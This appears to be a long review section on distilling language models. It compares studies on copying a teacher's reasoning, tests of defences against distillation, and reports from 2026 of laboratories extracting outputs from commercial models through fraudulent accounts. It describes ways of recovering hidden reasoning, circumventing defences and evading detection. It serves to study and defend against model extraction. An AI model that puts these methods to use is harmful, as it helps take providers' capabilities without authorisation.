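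In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton and colleagues (2021) used image classifiers to test whether distillation transfers all of a teacher model's knowledge to its student. In one experiment, the student had the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle have matched it perfectly, but its predictions were still quite different. Adding artificial images to the training set raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy on the test images. When the teacher was clearly more accurate than the student, however, agreement and accuracy rose together.

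Later work found mixed evidence on whether closer agreement with the teacher helps the student. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers also benefited more from distillation, although agreement never reached 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship between a student's performance and how closely its responses resembled the teacher's. It measured resemblance by shared wording and with a model that compares the meaning of sentences. Two correct solutions can differ a lot on both measures, so the weak relationship isn't very surprising.

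*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reports the best-known negative result for chatbots. The researchers trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. The trained models picked up ChatGPT's style and followed instructions better, but they remained weak at factual questions, coding and problem solving. Paid human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses because the answers sounded right.

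Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its advantage by training a stronger base model, the general model that developers later fine-tune into a product. But a competitor with an equally strong base model could easily imitate the product. Imitation also worked better in the researchers' experiments when all the prompts came from one kind of task.

This conclusion was fair in 2023, but it is less reassuring for model owners now. Open base models have improved greatly, and teacher models now write out long reasoning traces, which are much better training material than a chatbot's finished replies.

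### Learning from worked reasoning

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model showed how much difference the traces make. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. They also trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning instead, for more than 10,000 steps.

The distilled student scored higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning on every reported test. It averaged 72.6% against 47.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, and 57.2% against 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The student came close to R1 itself, which scored 79.8% and 65.9% and has more than 20 times as many parameters. Guo and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning to the distilled students, although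 they expected it to help.

A student may not need many examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions and collected reasoning traces for them from one of Google's Gemini models. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 8 of 30 problems to 15. Training on all 59,000 of their examples gave 16, while training on 1,000 random ones gave 11. With just 30 problems, small differences mean little, but the jump from 8 to 15 is less likely to be chance.

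A thousand examples can hardly contain all the mathematics needed for those extra seven problems. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that the student's original training had already included a great deal of reasoning, and that the examples taught it to use what it had learned. If so, the teacher supplied a way of working, while most of the mathematics came from the original training, which someone else had done.

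A copy can also look nearly complete on one test and fall far short on another. The Frontier Model Forum describes distillation as transferring capabilities with "minimal performance loss". That roughly fits R1's smallest student, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports scores of 81.4% for the student and 91.6% for R1. On JEEBench, which uses physics, chemistry and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, the student scored 32.6% and R1 scored 87.1%.

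In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students with up to 12.6 billion parameters on teachers' full probabilities and measured how well the students predicted general text. When a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of computing power that grows with the student's size. With enough data and computing power, ordinary training catches up.

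A copier is in the favourable case because someone else has already trained the teacher. But the result suggests that, for general text prediction, distillation mostly saves computing power. It may help more with skills that public text hardly demonstrates.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that a stronger teacher sometimes produces a worse student. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* reports the same pattern across several methods when the gap between teacher and student is too large.

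### What the exact trace adds

The owner of an obfuscated model could ship a program that returns only final answers, like the providers that hide reasoning traces. Hiding the traces protects the model only to the extent that a student trained on the answers alone does worse than one trained on the traces as well.

*Distilling the Essence* (2025) compared the prompt, reasoning and answer in training examples and found that including the reasoning mattered most. Griot and colleagues measured how much accuracy students lost without it. They trained students on Qwen3.5-397B's exact reasoning traces, on shorter versions rewritten by other models, and on answers alone. The rewritten traces averaged 9% or 14% of the original length, depending on which model rewrote them. The table shows accuracy across all their tests for students trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and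 leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Student | Exact traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8% | 50.0–50.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 62.0–62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2% | 81.5–83.0% | 78.1% |

Exact traces worked better than rewritten ones every time, including with a second teacher and with training that changed all the weights. But the rewritten traces kept most of the benefit, because Griot and colleagues had asked for versions that preserved the essential steps. A provider has no reason to preserve those steps in its summaries. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the summary from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini lists the planned calculations but none of the results.

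Zhang and colleagues tested summaries more directly, using R1 as the teacher because its real traces are public. They trained a student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on different kinds of material from R1. They also trained a separate model to write plausible reasoning from the question, the answer and, in some runs, a summary. This model learned from the traces of R1's smallest student, which is much weaker than R1.

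| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the student as it came) | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from answers | 66.4% | 29.7% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from answers and summaries | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| R1's exact traces | 79.8% | 44.8% |

Training on R1's answers made the student worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the student's developers had already tuned it carefully for problems like these, and that short answers disrupted its habit of working through them. On JEEBench, training on the exact traces added 16.5 points to the student's original score. Traces reconstructed with summaries added 8 points, and traces reconstructed from answers alone added 1.4. Against a copier with these resources, hiding the traces would have removed about half of the gain, and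 hiding the summaries as well would have removed nearly all of it.

### OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, reports a test of the same question with one of the company's strongest models, an "Astra-class" teacher that did programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two students started from the same model. One trained on the summaries that customers can see and the other on the exact traces, and both then had a small amount of reinforcement learning. The scores below are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens, and come from the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

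| Test and stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

OpenAI concluded that protecting traces limits how much capability a copier can transfer, and the scores support this. But on both tests, the student trained on summaries did better after reinforcement learning than the student trained on exact traces did before reinforcement learning. A copier with computing power and a way to check answers can therefore make up for some of what the provider hides. The scores compare the students only with each other, not with the model they started from, so they don't show how much either gained from the teacher.

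The order also reversed when the students had fewer tokens to reason with. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, while the student trained on the longer traces scored 13.6%. Students that learn from long traces tend to write long traces themselves, so this one may have run out of tokens. Griot and colleagues similarly found that students trained on exact traces hit the length limit on up to 15.4% of questions.

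Hiding the traces also hurts honest customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong.

### Reconstructing reasoning from a commercial model

Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on GPT-5 mini, which returns only answers and summaries. They collected 10,000 of each for $70.13. A student model trained directly on the answers and summaries scored 56.8% on MATH500, while one trained on reconstructed reasoning scored 77.6%. On JEEBench, the scores were 11.7% and 42.3%.

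The comparison behind these striking improvements overstates the method's benefit. The student had scored 71.2% on MATH500 before any training. Training on the reconstructed reasoning raised that score by 6.4 points, while training on the answers and summaries lowered it by 14.4 points, which accounts for most of the 20.8-point difference. In this version, the reconstruction model had also learned from R1's own traces. A student trained directly on the public R1 traces scored 79.8%, so a copier could have done slightly better without GPT-5 mini.

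The version with the weaker reconstruction model is more informative about what GPT-5 mini's outputs revealed. Training the student directly on traces from the smallest model distilled from R1 produced scores of 63.2% on MATH500 and 19.7% on JEEBench. Using GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries to guide the reconstruction raised these to 73.2% and 31.6%. GPT-5 mini's outputs clearly contained useful information, but the student finished only 2 points higher on MATH500 and 3.3 points higher on JEEBench than before training.

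With the stronger reconstruction model, raising the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 increased the student's score on MATH500 from 67.0% to 80.8%, although its programming score fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to be most useful when the teacher is much better than any model whose traces are public. That case would worry the owner of a frontier model most, but the experiment couldn't test it because R1 was about as good as GPT-5 mini.

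In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on four families of open models, then used it to reconstruct the reasoning of other models from only questions and final answers. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter student model on reasoning reconstructed from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, rather than on the answers alone, raised its score by 6.40 points on MATH-500 and 8.93 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

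They also checked whether the reconstructions resembled the model's actual reasoning. For the same problem, they compared a reconstruction from the model's own answer with one from another model's answer, and asked a third model which was closer to the first model's true trace. The third model picked the reconstruction from the model's own answer 57% to 65% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would be 50%. So final answers reveal something about the hidden reasoning behind them, though this test suggests it isn't much.

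Students trained on these reconstructions often did at least as well as students trained on the real traces. This conflicts with the other results, and each score comes from a single run. One possible explanation is that a very small student learns more easily from simpler reasoning than from a large model's own. Shen and colleagues caution that a better student doesn't prove that anyone has recovered the teacher's reasoning, but the result does suggest that a copier may not need to recover it.

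### How much comes from the student

In the first column of Griot and colleagues' table, Llama-3.1-8B reached 65.7% and Qwen3.5-9B reached 86.2%, though the two students are nearly the same size and were trained on the same answers. This 20.5-point gap is larger than any effect of hiding the traces. Training Llama on exact traces instead of answers raised its score by 6.7 points, which still left it below Qwen trained on answers alone.

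Sometimes a student model improves as much from training on its own answers as from training on a teacher's. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained an American open model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and improved its financial reasoning. A version trained on the model's own outputs reached the same score. The work covers one narrow field and comes from a company that offers the resulting finance model. But the second version is a useful control that most distillation experiments lack, because without it the improvement would have looked like knowledge taken from DeepSeek.

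The same experiment shows that students don't inherit everything. The DeepSeek model censored its answers to questions sensitive in China 45 points more than its answers to matched control questions. Its students censored no more than the original American model. If the training examples were mostly about finance, they would have contained little censorship for the students to copy.

Skills with checkable answers, such as school maths and programming, transfer best. The copier can discard the teacher's mistakes and later train the student further with reinforcement learning. One worked example can also help with many problems, since a student that learns to check its algebra on one equation can do so on the next. Learning where one composer was born, however, doesn't help with the next composer, so a copier who wants a teacher's broad factual knowledge has to ask about a great many facts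 or start with a student that already knows most of them.

Much less evidence exists on skills that are hard to check, such as good judgement in a long project. Ratings of these skills may be unreliable, since Gudibande and colleagues' raters mistook a confident style for ability.

### What nobody has measured

Where these studies report the student's size, it is at most about 120 billion parameters and usually under 35 billion, while a frontier model may have trillions. The tests are mostly short problems with one right answer, but leading models now carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. A student might match its teacher on every problem in MATH500 and still fail to complete such a project.

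Measuring how much a frontier model's answers reveal would require training two large student models from the same strong base model with equal computing power. One would train on the frontier model's outputs, and the other on the best material available without them, including the student's own outputs. The difference in their performance across many kinds of work would be the teacher's contribution. OpenAI's experiment comes closest to this, but it compares two kinds of output from the same teacher and tests only cybersecurity.

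## Tests of outputs designed to resist distillation

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but it also hides that reasoning from honest customers. Several research groups have instead tried to change the outputs so that people can still use them but a student model trained on them learns little. An owner could in principle build such a defence into a program and then obfuscate the whole program. Without obfuscation, anyone who holds the model's readable weights can switch the defence off and run the model normally.

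### Choosing words that harm a student

A language model can usually continue a sentence in several reasonable ways. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) makes the teacher model favour the continuations that would most harm a student model trained on them. The owner can't know which student a copier will train, so the method estimates this harm using a stand-in called a proxy student.

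The owner first works out g, the direction in which changing the proxy's weights raises its loss on a chosen test fastest. They then keep two versions of the proxy, the original with weights θ and a slightly worse one with weights θ + εg, where ε is a small number. Each possible next token v gets the score

Δ(v) = [log p(v; θ + εg) − log p(v; θ)] / ε.

The score is positive if the worse proxy finds the token more likely than the original does. Training the original proxy on such a token pushes it towards the worse version. The teacher then picks v with a probability proportional to

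exp(log p_T(v)/τ + λΔ(v)),

where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "then" 0.4. If λΔ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "then", the probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64, a change that a reader would hardly notice.

Savani and colleagues tested such a defence on maths problems, using a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion. When the defence held the teacher's accuracy at 70%, training on the teacher's traces made the student worse. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random, did the same damage only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

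At this strength, readers do notice. One published trace opens with a jumble of words about fiber, followed by an apology for not being able to help with sales calculations, and then a correct solution. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls this "anti-distillation hacking", because the reasoning degrades while the final answer stays right. Its examples include traces that switch to another language after an English question. Measuring only the teacher's accuracy misses this degradation.

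*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method called product of experts, which requires less computation. It gives each token a probability proportional to p_T(v)^(1−γ) × p_S(v)^γ, where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and proxy's probabilities and γ sets the proxy's influence. If the teacher gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1, and the proxy gives them 0.5 each, a γ of 0.65 produces about 0.68 and 0.32. This lowers the teacher's confidence where it is much higher than a weaker model's, which is probably where a student has the most to learn.

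They treat both methods as moves in a game. Let v(x, y) be the value to a student of training on output y for prompt x. The provider can change the model only within a limit, to avoid harming customers, and the student can then concentrate on the most valuable outputs. For a given v, the provider's best move is to multiply the probability of each output by e^(−λv) and rescale. The two methods differ mainly in how they estimate v. Both protect the model by shifting its outputs away from what it would otherwise have written.

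### Students that choose what to learn from

Most tests of these defences train the student on every trace equally. Allouah and colleagues also tested an adaptive student, which gives more weight to the traces that help it most. They used the same teacher and student models as Savani and colleagues, and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH.

| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
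|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by 5 points and the ordinary student's by 23. But it lowered the adaptive student's score by only about 5 points, so the defence hurt the owner's customers about as much as the copier. Product of experts worked slightly better against the adaptive student and took less time. It also produced more traces that a reader could check step by step, according to an AI judge whose scores agreed fairly well with a person's on a sample of 30.

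The adaptive student made no new queries and only reweighted traces it already had, so Allouah and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what a determined copier could recover. Someone with an offline copy could also collect far more traces than the few thousand in these tests.

Antidistillation sampling is also sensitive to its settings. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the proxy with a smaller model and kept the sampling strength the same, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%. Retuning brought it back to 82%. The provider of an online service can retune whenever something goes wrong, but a model owner who has shipped a copy would have to send out a new one.

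### Rewriting the reasoning

A provider can also edit the trace after the teacher has written it normally. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) instructed a second language model to rewrite each trace to make it less useful for training while keeping the answer correct. To improve these instructions, they had a model propose new wordings and scored each one by how much it lowered the accuracy of proxy students.

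On GSM8K, a student with 3 billion parameters scored 57.7% after training on the original traces and 8.6% after training on the rewritten ones. The teacher's accuracy rose from about 89% to 92% on GSM8K and from 65% to 87% on MATH. Ma and colleagues explain that the rewriting model corrected the teacher's mistakes. The rewriting model had about 120 billion parameters and the teacher had 7 billion, so the owner of a frontier model couldn't expect a similar gain. An offline version would also have to include the rewriting model, which was much larger than the teacher in this test.

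Allouah and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the student's collapse when they examined the rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had released. The median length had fallen from 240 words to 2, and 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer, so the method had deleted the reasoning for most questions. This fits the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that training on R1's bare answers can make a student worse. It may also explain why Ma and colleagues' own adaptive students, which paraphrased the traces or concentrated on their key steps, did no better, since a two-word trace has no key steps.

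The same paper describes a watermark that identifies a student after it has been trained. Ma and colleagues inserted a secret trigger and response into 10% of the traces, and students trained on them learned to give the response when they saw the trigger. With 20 test questions, they detected the mark in at least 99% of trials on three student models, with a false alarm rate of at most 2%. Unlike marks hidden in the weights, this one would survive obfuscation because it is part of the output. The mark doesn't prevent copying, and the owner can check for it only by querying the suspected student.

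TraceGuard makes much smaller changes. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) bases it on research suggesting that a few sentences in a trace, called thought anchors, have an unusually large influence on the final answer. Most of them plan the next step or express doubt, as in "Wait, I made a mistake". TraceGuard finds likely anchors by looking for common words that signal a change of direction, then alters the trace at those points. It needs neither a proxy student nor extra training, so an owner could easily include it in a shipped program.

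Hartman and colleagues also wanted to make the defence hard to notice, since a copier who spots it can adapt. They studied a simple case in which the provider adds random noise of variance σ² to the logits at k positions. They measured the difference from the original model by the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, and proved that it is at most kσ²/2. Changing 20 tokens instead of 1,000 makes this limit 50 times smaller. The proof covers random noise rather than the edits that TraceGuard makes, and a low limit helps the provider only if so few changes still harm the student.

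They report that students trained on TraceGuard's traces do worse than students trained on the originals, and present the method as a proof of concept. The harm seems unlikely to be very large, because a trace without its expressions of doubt still contains the calculations. Griot and colleagues' much shorter traces kept most of their teaching value, although those rewrites deliberately preserved the essential steps. Customers may also want the original sentences, since people checking a model's work often look for admissions of doubt.

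### When the student keeps training

Developers often follow distillation with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) tested whether antidistillation sampling still works when they do. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of maths problems for two small students. The defence was tested at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value.

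| What the student trained on first | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before reinforcement learning | after | Llama-3.2-3B, before reinforcement learning | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended traces | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Defended traces, teacher down 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Defended traces, teacher down 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
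| Defended traces, teacher down 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

For the Qwen student, reinforcement learning erased the harm done by the defence at the two lower strengths. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that tests without this stage can give a false sense of security. The first row makes the result less alarming for an owner, however, because the Qwen student reached 40.3% through reinforcement learning alone. Even undefended traces from the teacher added only 0.3 points to that score.

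The Llama student is a better test because the undefended traces did improve its score, by 3.6 points after reinforcement learning. Students trained on defended traces finished below the one that had never seen the teacher's output. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher, and they doubt that any provider would accept a 10% loss of accuracy. They are probably right about providers, but the defence did remove the benefit of copying in this case.

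Reinforcement learning can make up for flawed traces because it strengthens solutions that the student already finds occasionally. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation increases the number of problems a student can solve at least once in many attempts. Flawed traces may therefore be good enough if they get the student to solve a hard problem one time in 50, since reinforcement learning can then raise that rate.

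Summaries showed a similar effect. After reinforcement learning, a Llama student trained on reasoning reconstructed from the summaries and answers of GPT-5 mini or Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well on hard maths problems as one trained on the exact traces. But in OpenAI's comparison, a clear gap remained. The length of the reasoning may explain the difference. Claude's hidden traces for the maths problems had a median length of 175 tokens, so a summary could hold most of what mattered. OpenAI's cybersecurity tasks allowed far longer reasoning.

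### Defences that depend on seeing every account

All the methods so far work on one response at a time, so they could run inside an offline program. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for a provider that serves many accounts, some of which secretly belong to the same copier.

A language model's reply depends on the prompt and on the random numbers that select each token. A service normally draws new random numbers for every request, but in this method it computes them from a secret key, the general meaning of the prompt and the number of times the account has asked about that subject. Each customer still gets replies with the usual probabilities, and a repeated question still gets a new reply. But if ten accounts each ask similar questions for the third time, the service uses the same random numbers for all ten, and the replies overlap.

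Diao and colleagues analyse a simple case without prompts. Normally, a copier using K accounts to make T requests each gets KT independent samples, and the theoretical limit on the student's error from having too little data shrinks like 1/√(KT). With random numbers shared across accounts, it shrinks only like 1/√T. For example, 50 accounts making 1,000 requests each would collect 50,000 replies but only 1,000 different ones, making the limit about seven times higher. With prompts, the effect depends on how varied the task's questions are. In experiments with a 397-billion-parameter teacher, the method lowered students' accuracy in maths and programming.

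Unlike the other defences, this one doesn't reduce the quality of the replies a single customer receives. But it would be useless in an offline copy, because the holder is in the position of a single account, and the method is designed to give a single account independent replies. The program would also need to count past requests, but an obfuscated circuit has no memory and the holder can restart it at will. If the model's owner dropped the counter and computed the random numbers from the prompt alone, honest users could no longer get a different reply by repeating a prompt, while a copier could still ask different questions.

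Javaheri and colleagues think the most promising defences would examine groups of related queries, because a single query rarely reveals its purpose. Like account bans, these defences need a server.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, build a defence for image classifiers into the model's weights. They train a replacement model against a simulated copier, which learns from the replacement's answers to cropped, flipped and recoloured versions of the training images. The replacement learns to agree with the original on ordinary images while making the copier's predictions as different as possible from its own. The finished defence averages the outputs of several such networks with different designs. It doesn't need to identify suspicious queries, so an owner could obfuscate it like any other classifier. But a copier who queries it with ordinary images would still receive answers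 close to the original's, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that copiers may have data much like the owner's.

### Useful answers and instructive ones

An answer can be useful without helping much to train another model. A courier who asks for a short route through 40 addresses can drive it without knowing how the model found it, but a student model trained on that route learns little about planning others. In this case, the owner can withhold the model's reasoning and make the answer only slightly less useful to the customer. Someone copying the model could still use a large collection of good routes to judge a student model's own attempts.

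Someone who asks for a mathematical proof needs its steps. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a researcher and a copier might ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps would hurt both. Computer code is similar, since a customer who can run and maintain a program has a complete worked example of how to write it. The owner could make the model refuse a whole subject, but then customers couldn't use it for that subject either.

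Models that work as agents show their users even more. An obfuscated agent that repairs a customer's software could hide its reasoning, but the customer would still see every command it ran and every line it changed.

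## Reports of distillation from commercial services

Companies that sell access to leading models say rivals are already using the models' answers to copy them. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published accounts of distillation campaigns, and three US government agencies issued a joint warning in September. CNAS points out that American developers have invested heavily in protecting their weights from theft, but that distillation gets around this protection because it doesn't need the weights. It would get around obfuscation for the same reason. These reports are the closest thing to field evidence of what people take from a model through its answers, but nearly all of that evidence comes from the accusers.

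### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its reply) with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

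The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not look odd for a single programmer. Anthropic says the campaigns stood out when it compared accounts. Variations of the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill, arrived tens of thousands of times, and DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. The main targets were coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, and those grades could be used to train another model by reinforcement learning.

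Anthropic attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

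Ordinary customers are unlikely to produce this combination of signs. But Anthropic's post describes the records without publishing them, so outsiders can't check what they contain.

The 16 million exchanges were split very unevenly among the three companies. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on worked examples. CNAS says that even divided among the three companies, the tokens would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude".

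An equal division would give each company 8 to 21 times as much data as R1's dataset, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The actual division was far from equal. The table multiplies Anthropic's count of exchanges for each laboratory by Lambert's implied rate of about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
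| MiniMax | over 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 times |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |

DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. The token count may understate the value of its exchanges, since a one-word grade can decide whether a long solution counts as correct. DeepSeek may also have collected data that Anthropic didn't detect. Still, on these figures, DeepSeek took less data from Claude than one of its own training datasets contains.

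Anthropic later made much larger accusations against Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In a 10 June letter to two US senators, it alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* adds that these peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts.

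The two counts overlap in time, so we can't add them. The numbers of accounts are also hard to reconcile, because the larger count of exchanges comes with far fewer accounts. The 3,500 may be only the accounts active at the peak, in which case each sent about 850 requests that day on average.

*Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) puts the total in Anthropic's September report at almost 200 million exchanges across five campaigns, so Alibaba's alleged share was about three quarters. The report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, so its total may include some of the exchanges that the company announced in February.

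### OpenAI and Google

The campaign described in OpenAI's statement *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) was far smaller and had the narrower aim of obtaining the model's hidden reasoning. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, about four each, on 24 and 25 July. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation.

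Sixteen thousand prompts is a thousandth of Anthropic's February total, but exact reasoning traces are better training material than answers, as OpenAI's later comparison of student models indicated. The operators obtained the traces by querying the model, and OpenAI stresses that they did not break into a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. So an owner who counts only the intended outputs will underestimate how much a service can reveal through queries.

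OpenAI's attribution is weaker than Anthropic's. OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it was unclear whether the rest was related. CyberScoop notes that the statement contains no technical evidence for this, and OpenAI told the publication that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its article includes no reply.

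Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, also aimed at reasoning. CNAS converts this to between 1 and 2.5 billion tokens using Lambert's method, and says that Google did not explicitly name those responsible. Toner, by contrast, told the Senate that Chinese firms carried out the attacks that all three companies reported.

### The US government's advisory

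The broadest accusation came in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also identify which U.S. models' data went into particular Chinese models. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

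Some of the dates in the advisory conflict. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7, the first model on the list, came out a month later, so it can't have contributed to the original R1. The list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025, but the advisory describes R1 simply as a model from early 2025.

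The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an OpenAI account, so training on the model's outputs doesn't obviously belong on a list of improper extraction.

This is a reason to be careful with the advisory's claims about which model was distilled from which. It doesn't undermine the general claim that the six companies distilled American models, which agrees with what the providers say.

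### Defences on the server

A provider that runs its own service can look for signs of copying, which CNAS groups into what a customer asks for, who the customer appears to be, where the requests come from and how the customer behaves over time. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for personal subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business.

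These signals are often spread across companies. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud sends requests to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or replies with the models' developers. A copier who divides the work between OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon shows each company only part of it. CNAS argues that cloud companies also have less reason to look for copying, because their business doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead. Some of them host the open models of the laboratories accused of distillation. The agencies therefore want providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see.

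Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that copiers had exploited most often. OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts. According to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI has removed thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts in a week, with a marked increase over the summer.

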